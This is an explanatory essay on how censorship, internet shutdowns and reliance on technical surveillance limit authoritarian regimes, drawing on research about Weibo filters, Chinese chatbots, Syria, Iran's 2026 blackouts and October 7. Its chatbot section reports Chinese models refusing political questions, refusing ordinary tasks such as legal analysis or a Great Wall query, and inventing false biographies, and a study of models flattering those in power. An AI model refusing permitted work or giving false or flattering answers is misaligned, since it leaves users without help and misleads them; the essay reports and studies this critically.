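Regimes will probably get better at identifying people in disguise, because faces and gaits change slowly and vendors can measure their progress. The contest over coded wording is more even, since better language models will catch more of it but people can easily invent new codes. Leaving monitored channels gives the most secrecy but limits an organiser's reach. They could arrange a gathering of thirty colleagues over dinner without leaving a digital trace, but would struggle to bring out thirty thousand strangers that way.

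## Censorship that starves the regime's own AI

Software that sorts speech learns from examples of what people have said before. If repression makes people afraid to voice certain opinions, those opinions will be missing from the examples, and the software may not recognise them when people finally voice them. Yang and Roberts (2023) named this difficulty in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*. In a crisis, many people stop hiding their views, so the models perform worst just when the regime most needs them.

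### What people say and what they think

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's private views in public, out of fear or prudence. He used it to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. If most people hide their discontent, each discontented person thinks he is nearly alone, and the ruler thinks the country is calm. Then a small incident brings a few people into the open, which makes it safer for others to join them.

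Wen does this when he applauds the manager at a depot meeting. When he deletes a draft complaint, he is censoring himself. Self-censorship leaves a gap in the state's records, while falsification adds something untrue to them. *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 526 users of Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, about how and why they censored themselves when they posted, reposted and commented. Governments also add false material of their own. *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024) points to automated accounts and paid commenters who repeat official views while posing as ordinary users.

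Rulers had this problem long before computers. Repression can leave a ruler less secure because it hides discontent from him, which the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) models this formally. In the model, when a regime is repressive enough, neither the ruler nor the opposition knows how popular he is, so he may send out his forces when there is no threat or keep them at home when there is one.

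The authoritarian data problem would remain even if no official ever altered a figure, because citizens would still hide what they think.

A platform can keep copies of the posts it deletes, and each deletion labels a post as forbidden speech, which is useful for training. The main loss for the censor's own software is therefore the posts that people never write. Other developers, who collect text from the public internet, also lose the deleted posts.

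### Ten million Weibo posts

Eddie Yang, now at Purdue University, tested the argument on censorship. Farrell describes a 2023 draft in which Yang scored 10 million Weibo posts with a political-sensitivity model that a Chinese social media company used. Farrell doesn't know how Yang got the model, but it let Yang approximate the methods of working censors. Yang then examined how well such software performs when its training data come from people who have learned to be careful.

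Yang found that the software became less accurate at censorship as earlier censorship and repression increased, and that the drop was larger during political crises. Adding more data of the same kind barely improved accuracy, but adding posts by Chinese-language users of Twitter, which China's censors did not control, improved it significantly.

The paper's 2023 abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), called the problem a "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". The abstract of a later version, by Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, reports the same main findings but calls the problem the "authoritarian data problem". A university reading list, Reilly (2026), in *Democracy & Authoritarianism*, says the paper was published in the American Journal of Political Science. Neither the abstracts nor Farrell give the size of any effect, so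 they show the direction of the results but not their practical importance. Their descriptions would fit a fall in accuracy from 95% to 93% or from 95% to 60%.

A hypothetical example shows why a censorship filter could miss more in a crisis than in ordinary times, and why extra data might not help. Suppose that 10,000 people in a city would criticise the government if they felt safe, but fear silences all but the boldest 100. A filter trained on the posts of those 100 catches 90% of what such people write. It would catch only 30% of what the other 9,900 would write, because they would complain about wages and locked doors in words that rarely appear alongside politics in its training data.

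| | Critical posts, one per person | Posts the filter catches | Posts it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Crisis | 10,000 | 3,060 | 6,940 |

The filter appears to work very well in an ordinary month, but during the crisis its hit rate falls to about 31% with the same software. Ten more years of posts from the boldest 100 would provide more information about them but almost no information about the other 9,900.

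The example assumes that people who usually stay silent write differently from bold ones. If both groups used the same words, the filter would work equally well on both. The example also leaves out that some people who speak up in a crisis may be exaggerating to fit in with the crowd. That doesn't matter to a censor, who only needs to recognise what people write, whether or not they mean it.

### How much foreign posts help

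Accounts of the Twitter result seem to disagree. Farrell reports a significant improvement, and Yang concludes that the free world can help boost a regime's ability to censor. But the Hong Kong democracy activist Nathan Law (2026) argues in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that foreign data are only partly useful, because political discussion inside China differs sharply in language and style from discussion on Western platforms. He also cites research which found that such data did not offset the bias in the domestic data.

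Both claims can be true, because foreign posts can improve the filter and still leave a large gap. Suppose foreign posts raised the filter's hit rate on the 9,900 formerly silent people from 30% to 50%. It would then catch 5,040 of the 10,000 crisis posts instead of 3,060, but still miss nearly half. Farrell also mentions that people abroad don't talk the way people in China would without censorship.

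According to the summary of Yang and Roberts's essay on Journal of Democracy's *Eddie Yang* page, autocracies "have the advantage" because they collect valuable data from democracies. The experiment shows that foreign data improve a regime's censorship, but it doesn't show that autocracies have the advantage.

Law advises Chinese activists on Western platforms to write plainly instead of using the puns and code words common inside China, so that censors can't collect examples of the code. But plain political language is missing from Chinese platforms, so activists who follow this advice give censors a different kind of training material.

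### How the software works with human censors

The simplest automated censorship uses a list of keywords. According to ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship*, software on Chinese platforms checks every post against such a list, and posts that match are removed or sent to a human reviewer. Newer systems also use machine learning to judge the sentiment of a text or the contents of a picture. Law describes software scanning everything and people deciding the ambiguous cases.

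In *AI-tocracy*, Cao, Li and Yue (2025) studied a censorship system that a leading Chinese internet company developed and sold. They used several real datasets to compare its decisions with those of human censors. They also examined how it handled disguised keywords and whether it treated calls for collective action differently from other political threats.

The researchers found that the software's decisions differed notably from those of human censors. They concluded that the software's main strength was profiling users and sorting information on a large scale, which supports other forms of control. The difference doesn't show which decisions were right by the regime's standards, or that a lack of training data caused it.

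User profiles could partly make up for a filter that interprets new language poorly. If Wen has a record of complaints, the system can monitor him more closely even when his latest post looks innocent. Profiles are less useful against people who have always kept quiet, because their records are clean, and Yang argues that these are the people who suddenly speak in a crisis.

Leaked material suggests that companies are also using large language models to sort posts. China Media Project (2025) analysed part of a leaked dataset containing instructions for such a model to categorise texts for "public opinion monitoring". *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (Global Voices, 2025) reports 38 categories, from sport and culture to politically sensitive subjects. Nobody has established who made the dataset, so it is weak evidence of what any particular company or ministry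 does.

Many human reviewers remain. China Media Project says that many firms employ thousands of people to meet the government's monitoring demands, and some employ tens of thousands. Open Technology Fund's *A Silent, Silencing Industry* (2025) describes the jobs as low-skilled, low-paid and labour-intensive. Law also summarises leaked documents about surveillance and censorship systems that China exports. In those systems, analysts review alerts, decide how to respond and adjust the software's sensitivity.

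Reviewers who see only flagged posts won't find a new phrase that the filter misses, so platforms could also have them read a random sample of the posts it let through. Reviewers who grew up with the same censorship may also fail to recognise a forbidden reference, though someone can explain it in a sentence.

### Reading the public mood

An AI censor only has to recognise criticism that people have written, so better training data can fix much of its problem. A system that analyses public opinion has a harder job because it has to work out what people think from what they are willing to write.

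Suppose officials ask a model to summarise 100,000 posts about a new wage rule, and almost every critic has stayed silent. Even a model that reads every post perfectly will report that the public is satisfied. Foreign training data can't correct this, because the missing opinions aren't in the posts it has to summarise. At best, the model can warn officials that people may be afraid to post honestly, and those officials may not want to pass the warning to their superiors.

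Censored training data can add a second distortion. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that usually appear near it. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared embeddings built from Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia that operates under censorship, with embeddings built from the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China has regularly blocked. The two sets linked very different adjectives to concepts such as democracy, freedom and collective action. Yang and Roberts also showed how these differences affected software built on the embeddings. For example, a program that rates posts as positive or negative could treat the word "democracy" itself as a bad sign.

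Modern language models show a similar tilt even when American companies build them. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a research team that includes Yang and Roberts summarises its 2026 paper in *Nature*. In a typical collection of web training text, material from China's state-coordinated media was 41 times as common as text from the Chinese-language Wikipedia. When the team added more such material to a model's training data, the model's answer in Chinese changed from calling China an autocracy to calling it a democracy. The team warns that recently added documents influence a model unusually strongly.

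The team also asked GPT-5.5 about politics in 38 countries, in English and in each country's own language. The less open a country's media, the more often the answers in its own language favoured the people in power. The researchers have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to cause this.

A dictator who asked such a model how his government was doing would probably get a more flattering answer in his own language. But the study asked models directly about politics and did not test how they summarise posts. A model can describe China as a democracy and still report accurately that 300 of 1,000 posts are complaints about the police. It is still unclear how much the bias affects such summaries.

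### Chatbots that won't answer

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, on subjects such as protests, dissidents and ethnic minorities. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, though they couldn't always get that many from Baidu's Ernie Bot. They questioned every model in Chinese, and all but Ernie Bot in English too. The table gives refusals to the questions asked in Chinese.

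| Model | Share of answers that were refusals |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan (China) | 60% |
| DeepSeek (China) | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot (China) | 32% |
| ChatGLM (China) | 10% |
| Five American models | 0% to 2.8% |

Pan and Xu also counted answers that contained none of the correct answer's key points. DeepSeek gave such answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models they scored. BaiChuan and ChatGLM did about as well as the American models, at 8%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons.

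A lack of training data could explain some of this. Chinese text contains little about banned events, so a model may learn little about them and invent the rest. Pan and Xu tested that explanation by comparing answers in Chinese and English. All the models refused more often in Chinese, which fits that explanation. But this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. That gap shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't simply worse at answering questions.

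Company policy is the more likely cause of most refusals. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required developers to uphold "core socialist values", screen out illegal content and pass a security assessment before offering a model to the public. ChatGLM, which refused least often of the four Chinese models, came out before those rules took effect. Pan and Xu caution that their study can't prove that the rules caused the refusals, and that ChatGLM's academic origins may also explain its low refusal rate. Most of the models date from 2023 and the newest from early 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to chatbots in late 2026.

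For the regime, a chatbot that refuses to discuss Liu Xiaobo is working properly. The refusals become a problem if they spread to harmless questions or if officials depend on the same models. In Truex's interview, Jennifer Pan recalls asking DeepSeek about tickets and opening times at one section of the Great Wall. When the conversation reached a reference to Mao Zedong, the service deleted all of it. Molly Roberts says that DeepSeek sometimes refused to analyse Chinese legal documents for her, or got them wrong. A prosecutor who relied on it might have the same trouble, unless his version lacked the public restrictions.

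### What the argument doesn't cover

Chinese AI can still work well despite this censorship. Pan says in the same interview that Chinese models perform very well in many domains, and Roberts agrees, giving scientific questions as an example. Most of what people ask has nothing to do with banned subjects. The authoritarian data problem therefore applies to software that must recognise political speech or judge opinion, and has little bearing on software that recognises faces, tracks phones or checks documents.

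Large language models weaken it even there. Yang's 2023 draft used the kind of sensitivity model that companies had already deployed, which had to learn from examples what was forbidden. A general language model has usually been trained on a great deal of uncensored text, including some of the foreign material that Yang had to add. This material doesn't need to outweigh state media, because a few thousand accounts of strikes may be enough for the model to recognise one. The leaked instructions also show that a developer can tell such a model in words what to look for.

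*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* offers some support for this. It describes a model that distinguished censored from uncensored Chinese text with 91% accuracy. Its developers didn't test it on posts from a sudden protest, so the result doesn't show how well it would work during one.

Uncensored training data would not have helped a text filter detect the blank sheets of paper that protesters held up in 2022. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* points out that the wider movement against lockdowns had grown for months despite heavy online censorship. This fits Yang's argument, but it also fits the simpler explanations that lockdowns had angered many people and that they could see each other's anger in the street.

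The blind spot may not last long, because once people start to speak openly, their posts become training data, and officials can add keywords while engineers update the model. In September 2025 a live microphone recorded Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Law reports that discussion of the subject rose on Chinese platforms before censors suppressed it. A WeChat user joked about "immortality" to a colleague, but the message vanished from his phone and the colleague never received it. Few earlier posts could have taught the software to censor this subject, but the authorities knew about the broadcast and could order platforms to act.

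A crisis can move faster than that. If a crowd can gather in one evening, an update the next morning is too late to prevent it. A government can cut off the internet instead, but it then loses the posts its software would have learned from.

### Polls, petitions and elections

Dictators have other ways of finding out what people think. Farrell notes that they run opinion polls whose results only officials see and set up systems for citizens' petitions. Both let the state learn of complaints without showing citizens how many others share them.

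Someone who lies online may also lie to a pollster who knows his address. Petitioners usually sign their names, so they make only the complaints they think are safe, perhaps about a corrupt local official but not about the country's leader. Still, a ruler doesn't need an exact figure. If the share of people who admit to being unhappy doubles in a year, he has learned something important, even if many others are still hiding their views.

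Gehlbach and colleagues find that elections with limited competition can also ease the dilemma, because they reveal discontent in a controlled way. But in their model, a ruler who learns more from elections may repress more, since he can better tell real threats from imaginary ones.

A poll can help officials repair a filter by showing them which topics to check, but it can't supply the words that angry people will use. If a secret poll shows that bus workers in Wen's city are furious about unpaid wages, censors can send every post about wages to human reviewers for a month, including posts the software rates as harmless. The reviewers would then find the new phrases, and the software could learn from their decisions. This only works if the officials who conduct the poll report the result honestly.

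## Shutdowns that blind the state

A government that can't control what people say in a crisis can shut down internet or telephone service. Protesters then find it harder to agree on a time and place, and videos of police shooting at them take longer to reach the rest of the world. But the state's surveillance software gets much of its data about people from the same phones and apps, so the state loses that data too.

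### What a regime loses

Suppose Wen and his colleagues plan their strike by phone. While the network works, the mobile company's records show which phones gathered outside the bus company's office, and the messaging app holds their owners' messages. Police can use both to identify the organisers. If the government cuts mobile service across the city, the filters receive no new messages and the location records stop. In 1980, cutting the telephones would have deprived the police of much less information, because Wen's workmate could still have told the party official in person.

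A shutdown can also stop the state's own systems. Hospitals, banks, tax offices and police stations often send data over the same networks as everyone else, and if those networks stop, officials can't do their ordinary work.

A government can suffer either loss without the other. If it cuts mobile service in one district for an evening, it learns little from phones there, but its offices elsewhere keep working. If it cuts only the links to foreign countries, domestic services keep running, and it may learn more than before. Dabbagh's *Repression in the Digital Age* (2025), a review of a book of the same name, describes this happening in Iran in November 2019. Protesters who had lost their foreign apps had to rely on state-controlled ones such as Soroush and Rubika. Those apps lacked end-to-end encryption, which would have stopped the companies running them from reading messages.

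### Killings in Syria, with and without the internet

The best evidence that a shutdown deprives a regime of intelligence comes from research on the Syrian civil war by Anita Gohdes, the political scientist whose book Dabbagh reviewed. Her dissertation, *Repression in the digital age* (Gohdes 2014), argued that a government facing unrest must choose between restricting the internet to weaken its opponents and leaving it on to watch them. If it restricts access, it loses the information it needs to single out particular people, so its violence should become less selective.

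To test this, Gohdes built a database of killings by the Syrian government. In a talk that December, *Information Control & State Repression* (2014), she reported 191,369 documented killings between March 2011 and April 2014. She then sorted about 60,000 records into targeted and untargeted killings by labelling some by hand and training software to classify the rest. Words such as "arrest", "executed" or "found with hands tied" pointed to a targeted killing, while "shelling", "mortar" or a child victim pointed to an untargeted one.

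Finally, she compared the killings with internet access in each of Syria's 14 governorates, or provinces, rating access as full, often, sporadic or none. Where access was full, about one in four of the regime's killings targeted a specific person. Where there was none, fewer than one in ten did.

"Targeted" describes how someone died and doesn't mean the regime had the right person. If police arrested and executed a man they had mistaken for someone else, his death would still count as targeted.

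A shutdown also makes killings harder to document, which could distort the comparison. Gohdes estimated the number of missing deaths by comparing separate lists of victims. If two independent lists each contain 100 names and share 50, the true total is probably about 200, so about 50 victims are on neither list. This method can correct the totals, but whether the missing deaths were mostly targeted is harder to know. If deaths in secret prisons were the least likely to reach any list during a blackout, the fall in the targeted share would look larger than it was.

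*Repression Technology* (Gohdes, 2020) reports that internet access helped the regime target people, particularly in areas it did not fully control. Gohdes's 2024 brief for the Mary Center at the University of Copenhagen adds that digital surveillance mattered less where the regime could use more traditional intelligence, for example because it had "boots on the ground". This fits her theory, since a regime with soldiers and informers in a town doesn't need to read residents' messages to find a particular person.

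### Did the shutdowns change the violence?

Dabbagh objects that the shutdowns may have been a reaction to tensions that were already rising. If so, the fighting would explain both the blackouts and the indiscriminate killing. A general planning to shell a rebel town may cut its internet first, but he would have killed people indiscriminately even with the network on. Shelling may also destroy telephone exchanges, so the violence may have caused some of the outages.

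Gohdes found that state violence rose just before national shutdowns as well as during them, according to *Research Shows Internet Shutdowns and State Violence Go Hand in Hand* (2015), an article by the digital-rights group EFF. Her explanation is that the government planned the two together. In *Pulling the plug* (2015), she argued that governments have a reason to black out the internet during larger operations, because even a short interruption makes it harder for the opposition to coordinate.

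She also rejected the explanation that the regime cut the internet mainly to hide atrocities. The Wilson Quarterly's *War in the age of the smartphone* gives two of her reasons. Fighting increased significantly the day before a blackout, when the world could still see it, and victims were more likely to be civilians during blackouts and insurgents at other times.

This is a reasonable answer to the claim that the shutdowns were a cover-up, but it means Dabbagh is largely right about the amount of violence. If the regime planned an offensive and a blackout together, the blackout didn't cause the offensive. Gohdes's claim that the blackout made the killing less selective could still be true. The "boots on the ground" exception is the best evidence for it, because losing the internet should matter less to a regime that has other sources of information. But a regime is also less likely to shell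 a town where it has soldiers, so the exception doesn't prove her claim.

The study also does not test AI. The Syrian authorities used commercial spyware and detained people to get their Facebook and Twitter passwords. A regime that relied on software to pick suspects from millions of messages would presumably lose more information in a shutdown, but nobody has measured how much more.

### How Iran's shutdowns changed

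Iran has tried several ways to cut off protesters while limiting the damage to itself. Much of this depends on the National Information Network, a domestic network of websites and services that the government has been building since about 2012. It is supposed to keep the country running when international connections are down. The government has also given selected people "white SIM cards" that provide unfiltered internet access on their phones.

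| Shutdown | What the government cut | What kept working |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019, fuel-price protests | Most access to the global internet | Domestic network, for most people |
| September–October 2022, protests after Mahsa Amini's death | Mobile networks, from 4 pm to about midnight | Home and office lines; mobile service the rest of the day |
| June 2025, war with Israel | Most international traffic | Domestic network and white SIM cards |
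| From 8 January 2026, nationwide protests | International traffic, domestic network, white SIM cards, mobile phones and landlines | At first, a tiny amount of traffic |

Iran's evening internet cuts of 2022 were its most careful attempt to disrupt protests without losing surveillance. They ran for 13 consecutive days and totaled about 100 hours. Filterwatch's *Iran Internet Shutdown Technical Analysis January 2026* (2026), a joint report with several internet-monitoring groups, shows that mobile traffic rose above its usual level each day once service returned. The government could not monitor protesters' phones while the crowds were out, but it presumably recovered some of their communications the next morning.

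### The blackout of January 2026

The protests began on 28 December 2025 over worsening economic hardship. For the first ten days, the authorities slowed or cut service only in certain places, such as the districts around Tehran's Grand Bazaar and its universities. Some phones appeared connected but could not load anything.

On 8 January the protests grew sharply, and the Supreme National Security Council ordered a nationwide shutdown, which took effect over about seven hours. Computer networks announce routes so that other networks can reach them. At 3:12 pm, the state company that carries most of Iran's international traffic began withdrawing its routes for IPv6, the newer of the internet's two addressing systems. Few people would have noticed, because IPv6 carried less than 1% of the traffic into Iran, according to *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (Madory, 2026). At about 8 pm the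 rest of the traffic began to fall, and by 10:15 pm almost nothing was entering or leaving the country.

The company left about 98% of the routes for the older system, IPv4, in place and blocked the traffic on them. This made whitelisting possible, keeping chosen users and services connected while cutting everyone else off. If the company had withdrawn those routes too, nobody outside could have reached anyone in Iran, including officials.

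The government then cut off the domestic network as well as connections to the outside world, along with text messages, mobile calls, landlines and even the white SIM cards. Aceto, Persico and Pescapè (2026) reconstruct the shutdown from several monitoring groups' data in *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown*, and note that it exceeded the wartime isolation of 2025.

The state's own services failed within a day. Esfandiari and Payande report in *The Sovereignty Paradox* that cash machines and card readers stopped working nationwide. One-time passwords, which banks and government sites send by text message, stopped arriving, so people could not log in. Municipal portals and the land registry went offline. Pharmacies couldn't verify prescriptions, and hospitals lost access to records stored on remote servers. For nearly a week, even domestic messaging apps could not deliver messages.

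It isn't clear that the government intended all of this. Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Irans 2026 Shutdown* (2026) treats the loss of the domestic network as a choice to put containing information above keeping the country running. But according to IODA's *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran*, Project Ainita, which follows Iran's internet, thought the shutdown looked rushed because it took down both the domestic network and the white SIM cards. Haste seems the better explanation, at least for the SIM cards, since the government had issued them to keep its own people online.

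The domestic outage was also uneven. Part of the domestic network was back by 9 January, according to HotNews' *Blocarea internetului a avut efectul invers* (2026), a Romanian article relaying Guardian and CNN reporting. Filterwatch describes a decentralised messaging app that ran on domestic infrastructure during the blackout and served hundreds of thousands of people.

Some officials stayed online throughout. Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, posted on X at least 12 times on 9 January. Mohammad Marandi, a professor and government adviser, gave interviews to foreign broadcasters over high-quality video. The news channel associated with Hassan Khomeini, a grandson of the Islamic Republic's founder, came back online on 13 January, the day he publicly condemned the protests.

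Ordinary users waited longer, with text messages returning on 15 and 16 January. Domestic platforms followed on 17 January, at first for verified channels and accounts that the government had authenticated. Google Search worked again the next day. Broad access returned on 27 January, about 470 hours after the cut. On 12 February, traffic was still only 58.9% of its level before the shutdown.

### Counting the dead

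It is hard to say whether the blackout weakened the protests. A man in Tehran told CNN that it had drawn more people into the streets, out of boredom and frustration. Two weeks later the protests had practically stopped, and *Absolute digitale Isolation* (2026), an article in the Austrian newspaper Kurier, reports that the blackout made it harder for Iranians to communicate. But the security forces had killed thousands of people by then, which could by itself have kept people at home.

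The blackout did help hide the killing. About 36 hours after it began, news reports put the dead at no fewer than 65. By 24 January the government had put the toll at 3,117, while HRANA, a human-rights network, had counted more than 5,000 deaths and was investigating another 9,787. Anastasopoulos and Lian consider a toll of more than 30,000 possible, nearly ten times the government's number. The government has a motive to undercount, and the highest estimates are hard to check because witnesses couldn't send evidence out when the killing was at its worst.

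HRANA also counted about 26,800 arrests, so the regime could still detain people on a large scale. But the total doesn't show how officers chose them, because police can arrest whoever is standing in a street without any intelligence.

Iran's blackout fits the Syrian pattern, in which indiscriminate violence accompanies a loss of internet access. We can't tell from this case whether the loss of information caused the violence, because the government might have fired on the crowds even if its surveillance software had kept receiving data.

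### Eighty-eight days in wartime

The domestic network failed again during the war with the United States and Israel that began in late February. Iran tightened its restrictions once the fighting started, according to DW. Filterwatch reports that from 13 March the disruption spread to the white SIM cards, then to government platforms and the domestic banking system. *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (Amjadi, 2026) reports that the blackout lasted 88 days and that the government had begun to restore access gradually by mid-June.

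This makes it harder to dismiss January's failures as one night's mistake, though Iran was under bombardment, so war damage may account for some of the disruption. It also shows that a government can keep restricting the internet for months if it fears something else more than the harm to its own services.

### Police systems in the dark

It is unknown whether the police kept their cameras, face recognition and databases running during either blackout, and this is hard to find out from abroad. IODA, a project at Georgia Tech, sends signals to Iranian devices from outside the country and counts the replies, so it measures connections to the global internet but not the domestic one. Someone would have to take measurements inside Iran to find out, and the authorities could treat that as sedition.

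Whether a police system keeps working during a shutdown depends on its design. A camera that sends its pictures by cable to a server in the same city can keep working when the rest of the country is offline, but a patrol officer's app that depends on the public mobile network stops when that network does. Text warnings to the owners of cars carrying unveiled women can't have gone out while text messages were down. The failure of the municipal portals and the land registry suggests that the state had not isolated all its important systems from the shutdown, though police systems may have been better protected.

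### Egypt and the case for whitelisting

Egypt had no comparable way to protect itself. During the protests of January 2011, President Hosni Mubarak's government shut down the internet for six days by withdrawing the country's routes, which made Egypt almost completely unreachable online. Madory, who analyses internet outages for the monitoring company Kentik, told the Guardian that the government itself could not function. The shutdown did not keep Mubarak in power. He resigned nine days after service returned, though his fall had many causes, including the army's position.

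Egypt mainly lost working systems, since its police had little software of the kind this dispute is about. Whitelisting can prevent much of that loss by keeping banks, ministries and state broadcasters connected, so that a government can still pay its officials and issue propaganda while the public is offline. Madory thinks that if Iran's whitelist worked as planned, the country might be able to run in a degraded state for a long time. Global Voices' *Iran’s digital prison was built with the help of Russians* (2026) quotes digital-rights expert Amir Rashidi as saying that Iran used to exempt particular SIM cards and websites but now also enforces whitelisting in the network's infrastructure.

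The domestic network stayed up in June 2025, so this sort of protection is possible, but the failures of January and March 2026 show that it isn't reliable yet. A whitelist keeps a service running only if it also covers what that service depends on. Someone has to know, for example, that a bank's customers need a text message to log in.

With a separate network, police could still check identity cards, watch cameras and search old files during a shutdown, because none of this requires the public to be online. But China's police identified White Paper protesters partly by their phones, and a phone with no network leaves no new location records. Police would have to rely more on cameras, and masks and distance still make it difficult to identify people that way.

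### The data that a whitelist can't save

Neither remedy preserves the population's messages, because people who are offline don't send any. The people on a whitelist are mostly people the government already trusts. If Wen's manager can post and Wen can't, the platforms will contain plenty of praise for the government and no sign of a strike. The regime could mistake this for calm if it forgot that it had cut everyone else off.

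A government can recover some data during a shutdown by letting more people online. Iran has made merchants at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce verify their identities in person, register their internet addresses and sign pledges of good conduct before they get access. The authorities then have a name for each connection, which is more than they usually have. But a merchant who has just signed a pledge will be careful about what he writes. Some people will also find channels that the state can't easily read. In January, thousands of Iranians got online through smuggled Starlink terminals, which connect directly to satellites.

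Restoring ordinary mobile calls would bring back the location records, whether or not people spoke candidly, but it would also let protesters call each other. The government can reduce this tradeoff by cutting service only in certain districts or only in the evening, as Iran did in 2022. Gohdes's 2024 brief also argues that short shutdowns let a regime stifle coordination without a long gap in its information. They are a much better remedy for the lost intelligence than whitelisting, provided the protests are small or predictable enough for short shutdowns to work. Iran abandoned them in January 2026, once the protests had spread nationwide.

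During a blackout, the state still has the information it gathered earlier, and police can arrest people from last month's list. But those lists, like the censors' user profiles, are little help against people who had always kept quiet, and such people may make up most of the crowd in a large uprising.

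## The loss of human sources

A government that has cut off the phones can still learn from informers, agents and local officials who report what they see and hear, but it may have fewer of these human sources than it once did. Critics of high-tech intelligence argue that a service which relies on information from devices and networks gradually recruits, trains and believes fewer people, so it has nothing to check the devices against when they fail or mislead.

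A service's use of informers would decline in steps. Money would move from informers to equipment. Officers who run informers would stop winning promotion, so ambitious recruits would avoid the work. The officers who remained would get less practice and lose the skill. Finally, commanders would stop believing what people told them when it conflicted with the data. None of these steps is inevitable. For example, a service could buy its cameras with new money and keep all its informers.

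### Intention, mood and meaning

Phone records can show that Wen and his colleagues met in a canteen on Thursday evening. A workmate who was there can add that they plan to strike on Monday, that the older men are frightened, and that "birthday party" in their messages means the strike. Police might learn some of this from intercepted messages or a hidden microphone, but they can also ask the workmate about things nobody said aloud, such as whether the men would go home if the company paid them.

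Knowledge from human sources matters most when a signal has more than one explanation. On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that had ruled Gaza since 2007, attacked Israel, killing about 1,200 people and taking 251 hostage. From the evening of 5 October until two hours before the attack, its fighters activated 45 Israeli SIM cards, according to Connecticut Public's *What went wrong?* (2025). Officers at the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, noticed the activations but dismissed them because a similar number of cards had been activated at the same time the year before.

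A hypothetical example illustrates what a person on the spot could have added. Suppose one such activation in 20 is the start of an attack and the rest are drills. A grocer near the border reports unusual preparations before 80% of attacks, but also before 10% of drills.

| What the officers know | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| SIM cards only | 5% |
| SIM cards, and the grocer reports preparations | 30% |
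| SIM cards, and two independent sources report preparations | 77% |
| SIM cards, and the grocer reports nothing unusual | 1% |

A source who reassures officers, even by lying, leaves them less worried than the SIM cards alone would have. Something like this happened in Gaza on the night before the October 7 attack, when Shin Bet officers called some of their agents and the agents reassured them, according to JNS's *What happened to the Shin Bet on Oct. 7?*, an investigation based on interviews with current and former officials. Israel National News reported from the agency's own inquiry that one source had lied to his handler and another knew nothing. Officers either never called the other sources or got no answer.

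Even honest agents might not have known about the attack in advance. The Shin Bet believes that Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader in Gaza, made the final decision with a small group of associates about a week beforehand. A barber or grocer might have noticed fighters gathering, but only someone very close to Sinwar could have reported what he intended.

### Why a network takes years to rebuild

A ministry can put up a camera in a day, but an officer who wants an informer must first learn who lives in an area, which families matter and who has a grievance. He needs a way to meet the informer, who may be risking his life. Then he has to compare many reports with what happened before he knows how far to trust them.

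The Shin Bet used to rely heavily on what its officers called "basic cover", ordinary people such as barbers, grocers and street cleaners who described what was going on around them. Former officers told JNS that the agency later dropped these sources in Gaza and turned to more complicated recruitment. One of the officers said this produced a source "maybe once a year". Basic cover is easy to cut because these sources have nothing to report on most days.

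Ronen Bar, who became head of the Shin Bet in October 2021, set targets for recruiting agents in Gaza. The agency says it recruited many, but The Yeshiva World's *How Gaza Went Dark*, citing an Israeli newspaper report, says the effort produced no breakthrough. If so, two years were not enough for an experienced agency with a large budget to achieve one.

A police state can recruit informants faster at home, because it can arrest Wen's workmate and make him choose between informing and staying in custody. But he will be of little use if the other mechanics saw the police take him away, and an officer who has only just met him can't tell whether he is inventing things to get released.

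### The barrier and the intercepts

Israel had surrounded Gaza with defences above and below ground and watched it with cameras and other sensors. According to Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*, the army's 2025 inquiries found that confidence in the barrier had led commanders to station fewer troops behind it. They had planned for a worst case of about 70 infiltrators at two points, but around 5,000 came.

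Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a 'campaign between wars,' Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025) reports from the same inquiries that the army had built the barrier to control mass protests and stop small groups. The sensors were also vulnerable to attack. Ynet's *IDF probe* reports that Hamas struck the intelligence-gathering equipment at the start of the attack in the sector around the Paga outpost, where 18 soldiers died.

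Israel's intercepts were much better than its defences. Unit 8200, the army's signals-intelligence unit, had obtained Hamas's invasion plan, which the army called "Jericho Wall". The Shin Bet received it in 2018 and a more detailed version in 2022. Officials thought Hamas would not be ready to carry it out until about 2025. Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* reports that Hamas came close to doing so at least twice, in 2022 and 2023, and that neither the Shin Bet nor military intelligence noticed at the time.

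At about 3 am on 7 October the Shin Bet told other agencies that the SIM cards could point to an attack, without suggesting its size or timing. At a meeting Bar held at 4:30 am, officials decided to send a small team south in case of a limited raid. The attack began two hours later. The plan and a sign that something was happening had both come from devices, but nobody connected the two.

### Did technology crowd out the agents?

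One Shin Bet coordinator, who had worked in Gaza and returned as a reservist during the war, told JNS that the agency's sources there fell by about half between 2012 and 2023. The Shin Bet disputes that it neglected agents and says its Gaza divisions received significant budgets, especially for human intelligence. A former senior official said the technology was meant to help agent-runners. Nobody has published the number of agents, so outsiders can't check either account.

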